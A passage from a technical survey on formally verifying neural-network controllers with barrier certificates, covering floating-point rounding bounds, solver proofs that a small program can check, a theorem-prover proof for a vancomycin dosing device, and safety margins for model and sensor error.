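apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers. Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and A is the same factor after making every weight positive. With n inputs, κ is about (n + 1)u, where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers and 0.0005 for 16-bit ones. The formula covers every order of addition.

This bound reduces the share of images certified. For the digit classifier, the share fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though measuring the rounding errors in a 64-bit run raised it to 33.0%. With 16-bit numbers, Murray's method certified no images.

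### From classifiers to controllers

None of these experiments involves a barrier certificate, but the attacks carry over directly. Take the discrete-time system x' = x + u with unsafe states where |x| ≥ 2, and let the controller be

u = -0.5x + 2(1 - (2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴)).

In real arithmetic the second term is 0, and B = |x| - 1 is a valid certificate. On a 32-bit controller that adds from left to right, the second term is 2, and the system moves from 0 to the unsafe state 2 in one step. This risk is serious if the user doesn't trust the controller's supplier.

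Accidental rounding is easier to deal with. The barrier certificate B is normally used only in the proof, so the machine runs the controller but not B. A safety filter is an exception, because it evaluates B during the run. If the computed input is always within η of the exact one, the proof has to cover every input in that range. For u = -0.5x, this gives B(x') ≤ -0.5 + η whenever B(x) ≤ 0, so η can be as large as 0.5. The errors don't build up over time, because each step starts from a state with B at most 0.

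Suppose a three-layer ReLU network computes this controller. Each layer has at most 20 inputs and no biases, with ‖W‖ = 2 and A = 4, and the state is at most 3 in size. Applying Murray's formula three times gives η = 0.0002 for 32-bit numbers, which is harmless. For 16-bit numbers it gives η = 1.5, so the proof fails, although the true error may be much smaller. A tanh controller would need another error term, because Murray's theory covers only activations that a computer evaluates without rounding.

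Conditions with almost no slack are more vulnerable to numerical error. In the docking proof by Mandal and colleagues, the certificate has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. By default, the optimiser Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, ten times that amount. Mandal and colleagues may have changed this setting, but requiring a larger decrease would protect the proof better.

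### Proofs that a small program can check

Careful arithmetic doesn't protect against a bug in the solver. The solver can also return evidence that a much simpler program can check, as *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes for ReLU networks.

In the example above, consider states between 0 and 1. A violation of the step condition would need 0.5x - 1 ≥ 0, so the solver has to show that these two inequalities contradict each other:

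- x ≤ 1
- -0.5x ≤ -1

As in the earlier use of Farkas's lemma, the solver returns multipliers, here 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the inequalities by these and adding them gives a contradiction, 0 ≤ -0.5. The checker only has to confirm that the multipliers aren't negative, that the x terms cancel exactly and that the right-hand side is below 0. If the solver returns 0.4999999 instead of 0.5, the terms don't cancel and the checker rejects the proof. Rounding by the solver can therefore make the checker reject a true result here, but can't make it accept a false one.

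A branch-and-bound proof needs a list of multipliers for every branch that the solver closes, and the branches have to cover all cases. For d variables, d + 1 nonzero multipliers per branch are always enough. But the total proof can still be huge if there are many branches.

The constraints can also be wrong. The swapped bounds in Schwan and colleagues' formula leave the constraints with no solution, so a correct list of multipliers exists even for an invalid certificate. A checker that tested only the multipliers would accept that certificate, so a checker also has to build the constraints from the network's weights and confirm every bound. Gokavarapu's scheme includes similar lists of multipliers for the bounds.

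### Linking the network to the rest of the proof

A network verifier proves a property of the controller, but someone must still prove that this property makes the whole system safe. If people join the two proofs by hand, they may use slightly different versions of the property. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, avoid this with Vehicle, a language in which the user writes the property once. Vehicle translates it for training, for the verifier Marabou and for four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra).

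The largest example is a medical device that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The controller has five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. Marabou proves that no single dose can raise the concentration above a safe level, given the concentration at that moment. About 1,200 lines of Rocq then prove that the concentration stays safe at all future times, however many doses the patient receives.

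The Rocq proof relies on several things that Rocq doesn't check. The property of the network enters as an axiom, so users have to trust Marabou's answer and Vehicle's translation. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can detect a replaced network file by comparing it with a stored fingerprint, but this doesn't check the proof. Daggitt and colleagues plan to import proofs from network verifiers, which would remove much of the trust in the solver. The rounding problem would remain because Marabou assumes real arithmetic.

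Methods that check every candidate with a sound verifier do verify their networks, although Daggitt and colleagues describe the networks in neural barrier methods as unverified. These methods still leave a gap between the checks and the general safety theorem, which a theorem prover could close. Murray's method has a similar gap, because Rocq checks the mathematics but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

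### Errors in the model

Even a perfect proof covers only the model. The vancomycin proof, for example, treats the body as a single volume of blood. An engineer can allow for model error by adding a bounded disturbance d to the equations:

ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + d, with |d| ≤ D.

The disturbance d, with |d| ≤ D, adds ∇B · d to the Lie derivative, which is at most D|∇B|. If Ḃ is computed from the original model, the strict condition becomes Ḃ < -D|∇B| wherever B = 0.

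For ẋ = x + u with u = -2x and B = x² - 1, Ḃ is -2 and |∇B| is 2 where B = 0, so the proof still holds under disturbances of size up to D if D is below 1. Sensor error reduces the same margin. If the controller receives x + e, with |e| ≤ E, it applies -2x - 2e, which adds at most 2E to the disturbance. An error of at most η in the computed input adds at most η. The certificate is therefore valid if D + 2E + η is below 1.

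A sensor error of E can change the controller's output by up to LE, where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant. With L = 64, an error of 0.01 can change the output by up to 0.64. The certificate must hold with enough margin to tolerate this change, which is easier to achieve when L is smaller.

Daggitt and colleagues' other example, a car in a crosswind, shows how the errors share a fixed allowance. The state consists of the position p, the velocity v, the wind w and the last sensor reading s. At each step:

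- the wind changes by at most 1, giving w',
- the position becomes p' = p + v + w',
- the sensor returns s', which is within 0.25 of p', and
- the velocity becomes v' = v + π(s', s).

The car must keep |p| ≤ 3 to stay on the road. The verifier proves that |π(s', s) + 2s' - s| is below 1.25 whenever both readings are at most 3.25 in size. The following function is then a barrier certificate:

B = max(|p| - 3, |s - p| - 0.25, |p + v + w| - 2).

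If B ≤ 0, then p + v + w is at most 2 in size and the wind adds at most 1, so |p'| ≤ 3. The new value of the last expression is

p' + v' + w' = (π(s', s) + 2s' - s) + 2(p' - s') - (p - s).

Its size is at most 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2, so B is at most 0 again. The road's half-width of 3 therefore divides into 1 for the wind, 0.75 for sensor errors and 1.25 for the network. If the wind could change by 2 per step, only 0.25 would be left for the network.

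The proof applies only if these bounds hold. If an engineer estimates D from test data, the guarantee is at best statistical. Some errors are hard to express as a small disturbance. For example, a motor that responds slowly may briefly apply almost the opposite of the requested input, so modeling its delay usually requires extra state variables. The table lists each gap with a repair.

| Gap | Who is misled | Repair | Cost |
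|---|---|---|---|
| Condition too weak, as for x³ | anyone who relies on the theorem | strict condition | rejects some valid certificates |
| Residual from the semidefinite solver | a user who accepts the raw output | eigenvalue test or exact fractions | little computation, but Q needs slack |
| Rounding in the verifier | a user of the verifier | outward rounding or exact arithmetic | looser bounds or slower checks |
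| Rounding in the deployed controller | the engineer who installs it | add a bound η on the input error | little slack at 32 bits, often too much at 16 |
| Bug in the solver or its constraints | everyone who uses the proof | multipliers and bounds that a small program checks | possibly very large proofs |
| Mismatch between network and system proofs | the engineer who combines them | one specification in a theorem prover | about 1,200 lines of Rocq for the medical device |
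| Model or sensor error | the operator of the machine | bounds D and E in the barrier condition | slack, and evidence that the bounds are true |
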